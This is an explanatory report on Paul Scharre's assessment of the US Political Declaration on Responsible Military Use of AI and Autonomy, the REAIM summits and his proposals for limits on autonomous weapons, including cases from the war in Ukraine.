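# Paul Scharre on the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

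## What do the US declaration and the military AI summits ask of states?

Paul Scharre studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He thinks the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy sets out valuable principles and has won broad support. But he also thinks it lacks meaningful restrictions on the most dangerous weapons, in which he includes autonomy in nuclear operations and autonomous weapons that target people.

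The declaration is a short public statement, not a treaty, about how armed forces should develop and use AI. The US State Department issued it on 16 February 2023, during a summit on military AI in The Hague. A revised text followed in November 2023, and other governments can endorse it. Scharre's criticism comes from his Foreign Affairs article *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024). Six weeks earlier, Depp and Scharre had called the endorsements a success in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024).

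Scharre helped write a forerunner of the declaration, Directive 3000.09, which was issued in November 2012 and was the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He led the working group that drafted it, according to CNAS's biographical page *Paul Scharre*, while working on policy for new weapons in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Before that, he served in the US Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion, with tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. He left the Pentagon in 2013, according to TIME, and has worked at CNAS since, now as executive vice president.

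The Pentagon's 2012 directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). The Pentagon kept that definition when it reissued the directive in January 2023 (Human Rights Watch, 2023). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre more bluntly described such a weapon as "making its own decisions on the battlefield about who to kill".

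The directive does not forbid such weapons. Nor does it require a "human in the loop", meaning an arrangement in which a person must take part in a decision before the system acts. Any Pentagon office that wants to build an autonomous weapon must pass a demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains. (A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.)

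The declaration draws fairly directly on this directive. A note from the American Society of International Law, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), describes the declaration as an international version of texts that the Pentagon and NATO had already adopted, and lists the directive among the Pentagon's policies on responsible AI. Scharre is therefore criticising a document that is partly based on his own work.

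The United States introduced the declaration while the main treaty talks were stalled. Those talks are held under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which bans or restricts particular types of weapon. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and they decide by consensus, so one government can block a result. They adopted eleven non-binding principles in 2019 but, according to the same note, could not even agree on a definition of the weapons under discussion. The United States opposes a binding agreement and prefers statements about how existing law applies.

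### The November 2023 text

The revised *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is two pages long and contains a preamble, ten measures lettered A to J, six commitments and a paragraph of definitions. The best guide to it is a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary by Steene and Jenks (2023), *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Of the two, only Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped to develop the declaration. Chris Jenks advises the US Army on the law of war. They say they aim to promote the declaration, so their commentary is more reliable on what its drafters meant than on how well it works.

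The declaration and the summits cover much more than weapons. In the declaration, "military AI capabilities" include payroll software, recruitment tools, intelligence analysis and systems that advise commanders. The phrase "autonomous weapon" appears nowhere in the text.

Under Measure A, states should ensure that their armed forces adopt and implement the principles. Under Measure B, they should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", so that their forces use AI in line with their legal obligations, especially under international humanitarian law, the rules that govern armed conflict. They should also consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians. Steene and Jenks suggest training in the law of war and channels for reporting violations as other appropriate steps.

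Under measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI "with high-consequence applications", including weapons. The measure clearly draws on Directive 3000.09, whose review procedure Steene and Jenks cite as an example. Under the directive, with some exceptions, senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development starts and again before troops receive it.

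Under Measure D, states should take steps to "minimize unintended bias". The measure is limited to unintended bias because some bias is deliberate. In one of the commentary's examples, an army short of air-defence officers might want its promotion software to favour them. The drafters wrote "minimize" because they thought nobody could eliminate bias.

Under Measure E, relevant personnel should exercise "appropriate care" in developing, deploying and using these systems. Under Measure F, a state's own defence personnel should be able to understand and audit the methods, data and documentation behind a system. Steene and Jenks make clear that this gives no access to anyone outside that state's defence establishment. Under Measure G, people who use a system or approve its use should be trained to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to judge the situation they face and to resist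 automation bias, the habit of agreeing with a machine without thinking.

The last three measures are about engineering. Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses (H). States should test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life and, if it keeps learning after deployment, check that its critical safety features have not degraded (I). They should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended (J). In the commentary's reading, testing and safeguards should be stricter where a failure would be more serious.

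All ten measures are "non-legally binding", and Steene and Jenks explain that endorsing the declaration neither alters a state's existing legal obligations nor adds new ones. A government that endorsed it and then skipped the testing in measure I would break a public promise, but that alone would not break the law. The law of armed conflict would still bind it. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), a database entry that dates the revised text to 9 November, summarises the declaration as one that "requires" states to act, which is too strong.

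The six commitments are worded more firmly than the measures, with "will" in place of "should". Endorsing states will implement the measures, make their endorsement public, support other efforts towards lawful and responsible use, keep talking to one another, refine the measures and try to bring in more countries. They will also release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but each government decides what is appropriate. The text provides for no inspections, deadlines or penalties. Measure F also keeps audits in-house, so outsiders have few ways to check whether an endorsing state has changed anything.

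In practice, endorsement leads mostly to meetings. In March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, and the 54 states that had endorsed the declaration by then planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

### What changed between February and November

The February version had twelve points, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reprinted. Ten of them remain, reworded to varying degrees, as measures A to J. The twelfth point, on continuing discussions, moved into the closing commitments. Only the point on nuclear weapons was dropped.

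| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on their use | No mention |
| Care by personnel | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
| Stopping a faulty system | Design systems with the ability to disengage or deactivate them | "Appropriate safeguards", with disengaging or deactivating as an example |
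| Law | "Effective steps" to ensure only lawful use | "Appropriate steps" to ensure lawful use; consider using AI to protect civilians |
| Senior oversight | Covers "all" high-consequence AI | "All" dropped; officials should oversee "effectively and appropriately" |
| Principles | Adopt, publish and implement them | Adopt and implement "these principles" |
| Auditing | Auditable methods, data and documentation | Transparent to, and auditable by, the state's own defence personnel |
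| Training | Understand capabilities and limits | The same, plus reducing automation bias |
| Exports | Discuss how to apply the practices to exports | No mention |

Some edits weakened the text, but others strengthened it. The November version adds lines on protecting civilians and on automation bias. It also has a broader preamble. The February version of the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) opens by tying the use of AI in armed conflict to humanitarian law, and the November preamble adds that all military use of AI must comply with applicable international law.

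The losses are more substantial, though. An off switch was a design requirement in the February version but only one example of a safeguard in the November version. The measure on care no longer mentions "human judgment", and the closest remaining language is in measure G, which says training should equip people to make "context-informed judgments". The definition of AI also changed. The February examples of what AI can do, which DefenseScoop quoted, ended with "taking action", while the November list ends with "generating recommendations".

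In the February version of the declaration, states were to take "deliberate" steps against bias, the word the Pentagon used in its 2020 ethical principles for AI. By November this had become "proactive" steps, which is NATO's word. The change may reflect the influence of allies and partners, whom Steene and Jenks credit with a share of the work on the text and whose signatures the drafters were seeking.

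The State Department's February version of the declaration called on governments to keep "human control and involvement" in every step critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment, in the same words, in a joint paper of August 2022 for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records. The clause is absent from the November text, and Lawfare confirmed in March 2024 that the nuclear norms "were removed from the original version". Steene and Jenks examine individual words closely but do not mention the removal. US policy on its own arsenal did not change, and in May 2026 the Trump administration reaffirmed its commitment to a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

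Some accounts have missed the change and still describe the February version. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, for instance, says the declaration recommends humans in the loop for all nuclear decision-making.

### The REAIM summits and their documents

The United States launched its declaration at the first summit in a separate series, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the summit and South Korea co-hosted it, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). About 2,000 people came from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* describes about 25 panels open to the public and a closed meeting of 80 states, to which the organisers had not invited Russia.

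South Korea held the second summit in Seoul in September 2024. By January 2025 Kenya, Singapore and Britain had joined the two founders as co-hosts. The third summit was held in A Coruña in 2026. Its participants' REAIM Pathways to Action (2026) calls REAIM "a State-led, multistakeholder initiative".

The summit documents and the US declaration are easy to confuse because they were launched in the same place and share much of their vocabulary. The declaration began as an American text and is addressed only to states, covering how they should run their own armed forces. The summit documents come from the REAIM process and are also addressed to industry, researchers and civil society. Just Security noted that in February 2023 neither document mentioned the other. The Dutch foreign minister still presented them as connected. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*,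 Hoekstra (2023) thanked the United States for having "already responded to our call to action". Just Security judged the American text the more specific and ambitious of the two, and a reading of both supports that judgment.

The first summit's document, the REAIM Call to Action (2023), has 25 points, of which the first sixteen are mostly shared observations. One makes the fair point that armed forces may be at a disadvantage if they adopt AI too slowly, but may cause inadvertent harm if they adopt it before enough testing. Supporters also say they will work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions made with AI, and reiterate that safeguards and human oversight are important.

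The remaining nine points of the Call to Action are its requests. States should develop national strategies and principles for military AI, build up their knowledge through research and training, and share good practice. Researchers should study how people and machines work together and propose practical solutions. Companies should share their policies on responsible use, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. A government could do everything asked of it without changing any of its weapons. The Call to Action does not mention nuclear weapons or autonomous weapons.

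The REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024), from Seoul, is shorter, at 20 points, but goes further. It lists AI-enabled weapons and systems that support combat decisions among the uses that may deserve particular attention. It says that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and that people should keep an appropriate degree of involvement, including through measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". The Blueprint encourages legal reviews, confidence-building between states and further work on testing. It also says that efforts on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation.

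The Blueprint's fifth point restores the language on nuclear weapons that the United States had removed from its declaration ten months earlier. It uses the wording of the declaration's February version to stress human control and involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and adds that this is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". The Blueprint also acknowledges the US declaration as one of several parallel efforts, alongside the CCW talks.

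The US declaration still covers engineering more fully than the Blueprint, with requirements to define each system's uses and to monitor systems that keep learning. In *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary for RSIS, a research school in Singapore, Manoj Harjani welcomed the Blueprint's points on nuclear weapons, legal review and data, but found no guidance on implementation and no institution for countries to commit resources through. Harjani suggested that each co-host lead a working group on one issue, and that endorsing countries pay to expand the Global Commission, an expert body that the Netherlands set up after the first summit.

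## What does Scharre think these efforts have achieved?

Scharre has praised the US declaration several times, mainly for the range of governments supporting it and for its attention to testing. He has said much less about the REAIM summits. He spoke at the second, but he seems not to have commented publicly on The Hague's Call to Action or the outcome at A Coruña.

On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that other states had joined the declaration, and a UN General Assembly committee voted for a study of lethal autonomous weapons. Scharre told Wired, in *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails for Military AI* (2023), that the two events marked a "pretty significant change in the debate" of the previous several years. He did not explain there what had changed, but he may have meant that governments had found ways around the stalled CCW talks. Neither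 event limited any weapon, so either way he was praising diplomatic movement.

In January 2024 Depp and Scharre counted the endorsements as a success and stressed that they came from Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America as well as from US allies. They thought the United States, which had been open about its own policies on military AI, could be a "normative trendsetter", a country whose published standards others adopt. Endorsements from countries outside US alliances are better evidence for this view, because an ally may sign out of loyalty rather than because the ideas appeal to it.

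A month later, in Foreign Affairs, Scharre credited the declaration with "valuable principles" and said one of its key aims was better testing to make military AI safe. He wanted the United States to go further by sharing its best testing practices with other countries. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, explaining the process without releasing individual reviews.

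In an interview with the Carnegie Council, apparently from 2024, Scharre gave a Cold War precedent for sharing safety methods. American engineers had developed permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. By his account, the United States gave the technology to its competitors because a Soviet bomb in the hands of a rogue commander would have endangered Americans too. He thought governments might find similar opportunities in military AI. The comparison with testing is imperfect because testing makes an autonomous weapon more effective as well as safer, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

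Scharre was a plenary speaker at the Seoul summit in September 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024). On the sidelines he told Malaysia's national news agency, Bernama (2024), that the laws of war must apply to AI but that there were still no specific rules on its military use. He wanted countries to decide which uses are acceptable. He thought this was possible because countries had agreed on rules for warfare before, and he cited the efforts to ban landmines, cluster munitions, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons, though he added that such efforts are "not always successful".

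Those precedents are uneven. The ban on blinding lasers has worked "remarkably well to date", according to a 2022 report from CNAS, Scharre's think tank. But the United States, Russia and China have never joined the treaties against antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Scharre wrote in Foreign Affairs that a ban on autonomous weapons would be meaningless without the major military powers. His examples are good evidence that many states can agree to prohibit a particular weapon, but much weaker evidence that the strongest states will agree to do so.

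More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by the time of Scharre's Seoul remarks, but he still saw no specific rules. He seems to regard principles as a useful start, but agreeing on rules as the main task. A principle of adequate testing lets each army decide what is adequate, while a rule against autonomous weapons that target people would ban those weapons however well an army thought it had tested them.

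He cares less about whether such a rule is legally binding. In Foreign Affairs, he was open to adopting a minimum standard of human involvement either as law or as a "politically binding declaration". He also listed the US-led declaration among the forums where governments could pursue his proposals. So he thinks governments could use the declaration to agree on something more specific, and he does not object to its voluntary form as such.

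### Who has endorsed the declaration?

No country other than the United States publicly signed the February 2023 version of the declaration, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). An earlier CNAS commentary (2023) warned that the declaration could "die on the vine" without significant American effort.

The effort came that autumn. More than half of the new signatories were European, but Libya and the Dominican Republic also joined. The endorsing states included Malawi and came from all five of the UN's regional groups, as Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, pointed out in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (2024). DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new 'responsible AI' declaration* (2024) reported that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for autonomous weapons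 policy, was proud that the list was "not just the usual suspects".

China and Russia did not join. Wang, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, reported that analysts thought China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options. The number of countries that had joined was still rising that month, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, by Vergun (2023) for the Pentagon's news service.

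| Date | States that had endorsed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | The United States only | CNAS |
| 1 November 2023 | 31, or 32 by another count | *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails for Military AI*; Steene and Jenks |
| 13 November 2023 | 45 | Wang |
| Mid-November 2023 | 47 | Vergun |
| 9 January 2024 | 51, including the United States | DefenseScoop |
| 19–20 March 2024 | 54 | Akin Gump |

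Small differences between the counts may come from whether they include the United States. Kahn's figure, for example, was 49 in late January 2024. Even so, the pace slowed from about twenty new states in the ten weeks after the London announcement to about three in the next ten. Others may have joined since March 2024.

Brianna Rosen, a senior fellow at Just Security, said in September 2024 that Israel, too, had endorsed neither the declaration nor any of the other government initiatives. She noted in Just Security's *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit* (2024) that Israel was one of the few states then using AI tools on the battlefield. Scharre was right about the breadth of support, but several of the states whose conduct matters most had not endorsed the declaration.

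### Falling support at the summits

The REAIM documents have had a similar problem with the major powers, and it has grown worse. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) gives the figures for the first two summits and the late February figure for the third. The July figure comes from the list of names in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

| Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
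|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, 40 by late February, 45 by July | No | No |

Russia endorsed none of the three and was not invited to the summits in The Hague or Seoul. About two-thirds of the countries on the A Coruña list are European. The list includes Ukraine and Pakistan but not India or Israel. Poland and the three Baltic states, all NATO members that border Russia, are also absent.

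Of the 85 states that attended the A Coruña summit, fewer than half endorsed the document at first. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which each government wants responsible limits but fears restricting itself while its adversaries do not. China did send a delegation, which set out its own idea of "human-centered military artificial intelligence", as Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported. The summit had also been postponed from the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks it lost momentum during the delay.

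Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, had another explanation. She said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. If she is right, that is bad news for Scharre, because it suggests that governments drop out as texts become more specific. But A Coruña is a weak test of this, because the document was still voluntary and fairly mild. For instance, it encouraged states to share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security". The quarrel between Washington and Europe could also explain much of the fall by itself.

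A month after the A Coruña summit, Scharre published *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, 2026), which mentioned neither the summit nor the US declaration. He argued that armed forces need rules because they will want their weapons to work as intended. He supported the Pentagon's push for speed but said its processes for checking AI systems would have to catch up. He still argued for testing, but this time to the Pentagon and on grounds of military self-interest.

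### Does the United States still promote its declaration?

There is little sign that it does. In October 2025 the American delegation told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the United States set the "global gold standard for responsible military use of AI" and that efforts to control AI through the UN were counterproductive. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) does not mention the declaration.

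The United States' *Explanation of vote*, in which the delegation gave its reasons for opposing a resolution on military AI, does not mention the declaration. The delegation cited the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy and ethical principles as proof of American leadership. It also said that it welcomed engagement with other countries through channels outside the UN. The omission is significant because the declaration was the obvious example of such engagement.

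By February 2026 Horowitz had left the Pentagon. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, he and Kahn wrote that the United States was stepping back from leadership on the subject. They referred to capacity-building work "previously done" under the declaration and suggested that the REAIM summits could take over some of it. The United States seems to have stopped working on the declaration, though it does not appear to have renounced it.

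American votes at the UN have changed more visibly. In 2024 the United States supported a General Assembly resolution on military AI. In 2025 it opposed a similar one, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also opposed. The United States also switched from yes to no on autonomous weapons, in a vote of 164 to 6. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) lists the change of administration and rising international tension among the likely reasons. Also on 1 December, the United States voted against a resolution on AI in nuclear command, along with Britain and France, according to the United Nations.

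The military AI resolution asked for very little. Its main practical result was three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first on the subject under UN auspices. Klare (2026) noted that the United States was among the countries that did not attend. Of the two developments Scharre welcomed in November 2023, the UN discussions have continued with very large majorities but without American support, while the declaration, which depended on American effort, has apparently stalled.

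### How much is an endorsement worth?

Kahn made the most optimistic case for the declaration. She told Wired that it was "incredibly significant" and could be a practical path towards a binding agreement on how armed forces develop, test and use AI. She thought its contents were "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to".

In her later article, Kahn explains how such a path might work. She treats the declaration as a confidence-building measure, in which states share information so they are less likely to misread one another. Her Cold War examples include the hotline between Washington and Moscow, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, and the 1975 commitment to give advance notice of large troop movements. Each dealt with a narrow problem, and together they shaped what states expected of one another. Similarly, endorsing states could compare how they apply the principles and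 add agreements on particular uses of AI. Kahn insisted that the declaration was only a first step and that states needed a way to measure their progress.

The analogy is imperfect because the Cold War measures worked between rivals, and America's main rivals have not endorsed the declaration. The declaration may still help the states that have joined avoid accidents, but it can do little to reassure the United States and China about each other's weapons.

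Rosen, less impressed by agreement on common sense, called the principles in the Seoul Blueprint "quite banal" and the "lowest common denominator" among experts. She said about 30 of the governments represented in Seoul had still not endorsed them. But she saw some use in the exercise. She wanted the United States to keep recruiting countries to its own declaration and to use its leverage over Israel. She also wanted governments to publish redacted versions of their policies, collect examples of responsible use, and work out how international law applies to specific cases.

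Both therefore want concrete work to follow the signatures, but they mainly disagree about how much the signatures matter without it. Rosen is more convincing on this point. If a government can endorse a text without changing anything, its endorsement is weak evidence of how its army will behave. Refusing to endorse is also hard to interpret. China did not endorse the Blueprint, but according to Rosen, Chinese representatives in Seoul privately expressed concern about Israel's use of AI in Gaza.

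Scharre has also warned that restraints can vanish once a war begins. In the Carnegie Council interview, he recalled that many people were uneasy after the First World War about unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning. Within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States declared unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. It had accepted treaty limits on submarine attacks in 1930, so the example is a reason to doubt binding rules as well as voluntary principles.

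Scharre saw a possible parallel in Gaza. The magazine 972 alleged that Israel had changed how it used AI after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. Scharre stressed that the Israeli military denied the report, and he did not rest his argument on it. He argued that armed forces may start using AI within one set of legal and ethical limits and then move those limits as a war becomes more urgent.

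## What does he say they leave out on autonomous weapons?

Scharre makes his central criticism in a single sentence of his Foreign Affairs article, writing that the declaration "lacks meaningful restrictions on the most dangerous forms of autonomous weapons". He objects that it doesn't prohibit any weapon, not even one built to target people. The summit documents don't prohibit any either.

### Why not ban them all?

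Scharre thinks a complete ban on autonomous weapons has almost no chance. Governments do not yet know how harmful or useful these weapons will be, and he argued that they will not give up a potentially valuable weapon because of uncertain claims about future harm. In Ukraine, for example, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots and try to find and kill the pilots. A drone that needs no link or pilot avoids both tactics. At least 30 countries also have air and missile defences, or similar systems on vehicles, that can intercept incoming fire automatically under human supervision. A complete ban would have to exempt these systems or require countries to retire them.

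He was blunter in the interview with 80,000 Hours, apparently from late 2025, calling a total ban "just not realistic" and noting that none of the major military powers had said they supported one. He thought campaigners were relying too much on the landmine and cluster munition treaties, which date from a friendlier period after the Cold War. He said countries have looked at landmines quite differently since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that anyone who wants to deny Ukrainians a weapon that might help them needs a very strong case.

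But he also worries about having no limits. Autonomous weapons could conceivably spare civilians by hitting combatants more precisely, he wrote in Foreign Affairs, but a state that wanted to punish a population could use them to kill thousands at a time. He also expects a competition in speed, in which each side automates to keep up with the other until people can no longer control the fighting or end it. He bases this forecast partly on high-speed stock trading, and told 80,000 Hours that it might take several decades to come true, so the danger to civilians is closer.

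Scharre partly blames the lack of limits on the CCW's consensus rule, which he called "a recipe for dysfunction". Russia and the United States have staunchly opposed a treaty ban there, arguing that the existing law of war is enough. Supporters of a ban took the issue to the General Assembly in 2023 because it can act without consensus. But Scharre also thinks a ban is meaningless without the major military powers, and a majority vote could not make Russia or the United States join one. He therefore suggests asking for less than a ban, in the hope that they will accept it.

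### His four proposals

He made five proposals in Foreign Affairs, one of them on nuclear weapons. Another is a minimum standard of human involvement in decisions to kill. Whoever authorises an attack would need enough specific information about the target, weapon, surroundings and context to judge whether the attack is lawful. Countries could also agree to restrict any use of an autonomous weapon to a certain area, period and set of targets.

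Those restrictions matter because information goes out of date. A commander may know at noon that only enemy armour is moving through a valley but not know who is there by evening. Scharre admitted that the standard would legitimise autonomous weapons used within its terms. The declaration does not say what a person must know before an attack. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre also raised the idea of "human circuit breakers", which would stop a system after a certain point unless a person acted to let it continue.

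He would also ban antipersonnel autonomous weapons. Many combatants wear no uniform, and even humans struggle to tell them from civilians. He thinks it would be much harder for an algorithm to tell whether someone holding a rifle is a fighter or a farmer protecting his land, or whether a soldier is really surrendering or pretending to. He concluded that the harm these weapons could do far exceeds their military value.

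He gave more reasons to 80,000 Hours. If jamming cuts communications with a swarm sent to destroy enemy radars, autonomy may be the only way to complete the attack. People are slower-moving targets, so an operator can usually stay involved. A crew can also climb out of a targeted tank and run away, he said, but people can't escape a weapon that targets people, because "you can't stop being a person". He also worried that an army might let software label people as enemies based on their phone contacts, location or social media.

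Scharre's proposal on testing is the closest to what the declaration already asks for, but he wants the United States to teach other countries how to test. The United States once gave its rivals the technology for permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that this history suggested to him that governments can separate technology that makes a weapon safer from technology that makes it more capable. The United States could start sharing test methods without waiting for Russia or China. It would have a reason to include China, though, because Scharre worries that the Chinese military, feeling that it is behind, may field unreliable systems to catch up.

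The last proposal deals with accidental encounters between drones. Iranian air defences shot down an American Global Hawk over the Strait of Hormuz in 2019, and in March 2023 a Russian fighter interfered with an American Reaper over the Black Sea and made it crash. People were controlling both drones remotely, so people decided how to respond. An autonomous drone would do what it was programmed to do, and if that meant firing back, it could escalate a crisis without anyone choosing to.

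Scharre's model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which he credits with reducing unplanned incidents between the American and Soviet navies. States would agree on how their autonomous systems behave near each other and how to signal what those systems will do. He responded to the objection that such rules would collapse in wartime in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying they are meant for peacetime disputes between countries that do not want a war. He doesn't think a drone collision would start a full-scale war by itself, unless leaders were looking for an excuse. Such an agreement is probably the easiest of the four to negotiate, because no country has to give up a weapon.

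### A drone that hunts armed people

An imaginary case shows how much the ban differs from the declaration. Suppose an army builds a small drone that searches an area and attacks anyone carrying a rifle. The army's lawyers approve it for parts of the front that civilians have left. Senior officials review it, engineers write down its intended use and test it for that use, operators complete a training course, and the drone has an off switch. In the tests it recognises 99 percent of rifles. The army has followed the declaration and can field the drone.

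Then the front moves into farmland, where 100 of the 1,000 people carrying rifles are farmers guarding their property. If the drone performs just as it did in the tests, it will attack about 990 people, including about 99 farmers. The tests accurately measured how well the drone recognizes rifles, but not how well it identifies enemies. Scharre draws this distinction in both interviews. A machine with enough images could probably tell a rifle from a rake better than a person could, because that is a question of fact. Whether someone holding a rifle is an enemy depends on what he has been doing and what is normal in the area.

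A soldier who is trying to surrender may still be holding a rifle, and the drone would attack him too. Better operator training would not protect the soldier, because the operator is not there to see him trying to surrender.

The declaration offers some protection. Farmland is outside the drone's defined use, so a careful army would ground the drone, and attacking civilians or surrendering soldiers remains illegal whatever the declaration says. But this protection depends on the army noticing the change and acting on it during a war. Scharre's ban would have stopped the project at the start, whatever the test results, but would still allow the same army to build a drone that hunts armoured vehicles.

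Scharre once had to make this kind of decision himself. As a Ranger in Afghanistan, he watched a man through a rifle scope, unsure whether the man was a scout reporting by radio or a goat herder. When the man began to sing, Scharre thought a scout was unlikely to sing his reports, and left him alone. He doubts that a machine would have picked up on the song. That doubt may not hold as AI improves, and he told 80,000 Hours that he could imagine systems able to weigh such context, though he would be very cautious about using them. Technical progress is less likely to weaken his point about surrender and escape, because it concerns what happens to people when the weapon is wrong.

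### The killings in Ukraine

When Scharre wrote his article, the best-known case was an unverified claim by the Ukrainian company Saker that its drone had carried out small-scale autonomous attacks. Better evidence emerged in 2026. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, ten autonomous drones had come down on a field near Bakhmut about two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI had identified the targets, and that once his side launched the drones, "we know everything will be dead" in the selected area.

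Scharre's ban would forbid that attack. His minimum standard might forbid it too, because although the operators had limited the area, they seem from Kokhanovskyy's description to have known little about who was in it. The attack also counts against Scharre's earlier claim that antipersonnel autonomous weapons were worth little compared with the harm they could do, since a country fighting for its survival had thought them worth trying. He partly conceded this to 80,000 Hours, saying that there was a military case for them in Ukraine because of heavy jamming, though he still considered them less critical than autonomous weapons aimed at equipment.

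In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drone had been programmed to destroy propane tanks and that it was flying without any link to its operators when it failed to clear a building and exploded near people taking shelter. Rosenquist (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation*, cites a New York Times report that the onboard AI chose the specific object to attack.

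This case is harder for Scharre because the weapon was aimed at equipment, so his ban would have allowed it, yet civilians died. Testing might have revealed that the drone could not reliably avoid buildings. His minimum standard is more relevant, but it is unclear how it would apply. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim". Scharre wants operators to have specific information about the target, but he also accepts weapons limited to certain kinds of target, and he has not said how specific the information must be. If a category is enough, the standard permits much of what happened in Zaporizhzhia.

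The distinction between people and equipment still fits one way autonomous weapons are used. The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukraine used autonomous Hornet drones in June 2026 to cut supply routes between Russia and Crimea. Scharre's rules would allow such attacks if they met his minimum standard, but a total ban would prohibit them.

### Could such a ban be defined and enforced?

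Horowitz and Kahn doubt that people in this debate are discussing the same thing. They complain in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published in October 2026, that people use "autonomous weapon" for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a machine that decides for itself whom to kill. They see autonomy as a spectrum, so for them the useful question is how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. Negotiators in Geneva only recently agreed on how to characterise autonomous weapons, and they still have no definition.

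Scharre's ban avoids some of this trouble because it depends on what the weapon attacks, and a person is easier to define than a degree of autonomy. But it would still have to specify what counts as a human choosing the target. If an operator picks out one soldier and the drone finishes the attack after losing its link, the operator has chosen the target. It is less clear whether that is true when the operator marks a trench and the drone attacks whoever is in it. Scharre's short description of the ban doesn't settle such cases, which a workable ban would have to do.

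Horowitz and Kahn also distinguish weapons from software that recommends targets to commanders, who then decide whether to attack. Scharre's ban would not cover this software, although armies already use it widely. This is a good reason not to focus on autonomous weapons at the expense of other military AI. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which disagrees with Horowitz and Kahn about much else, also brought up such systems before the Seoul summit and cited Israel's use in Gaza of one that suggested people to strike. The declaration has an advantage over Scharre's ban here, because its measures on training and automation bias apply to this software as well as to weapons.

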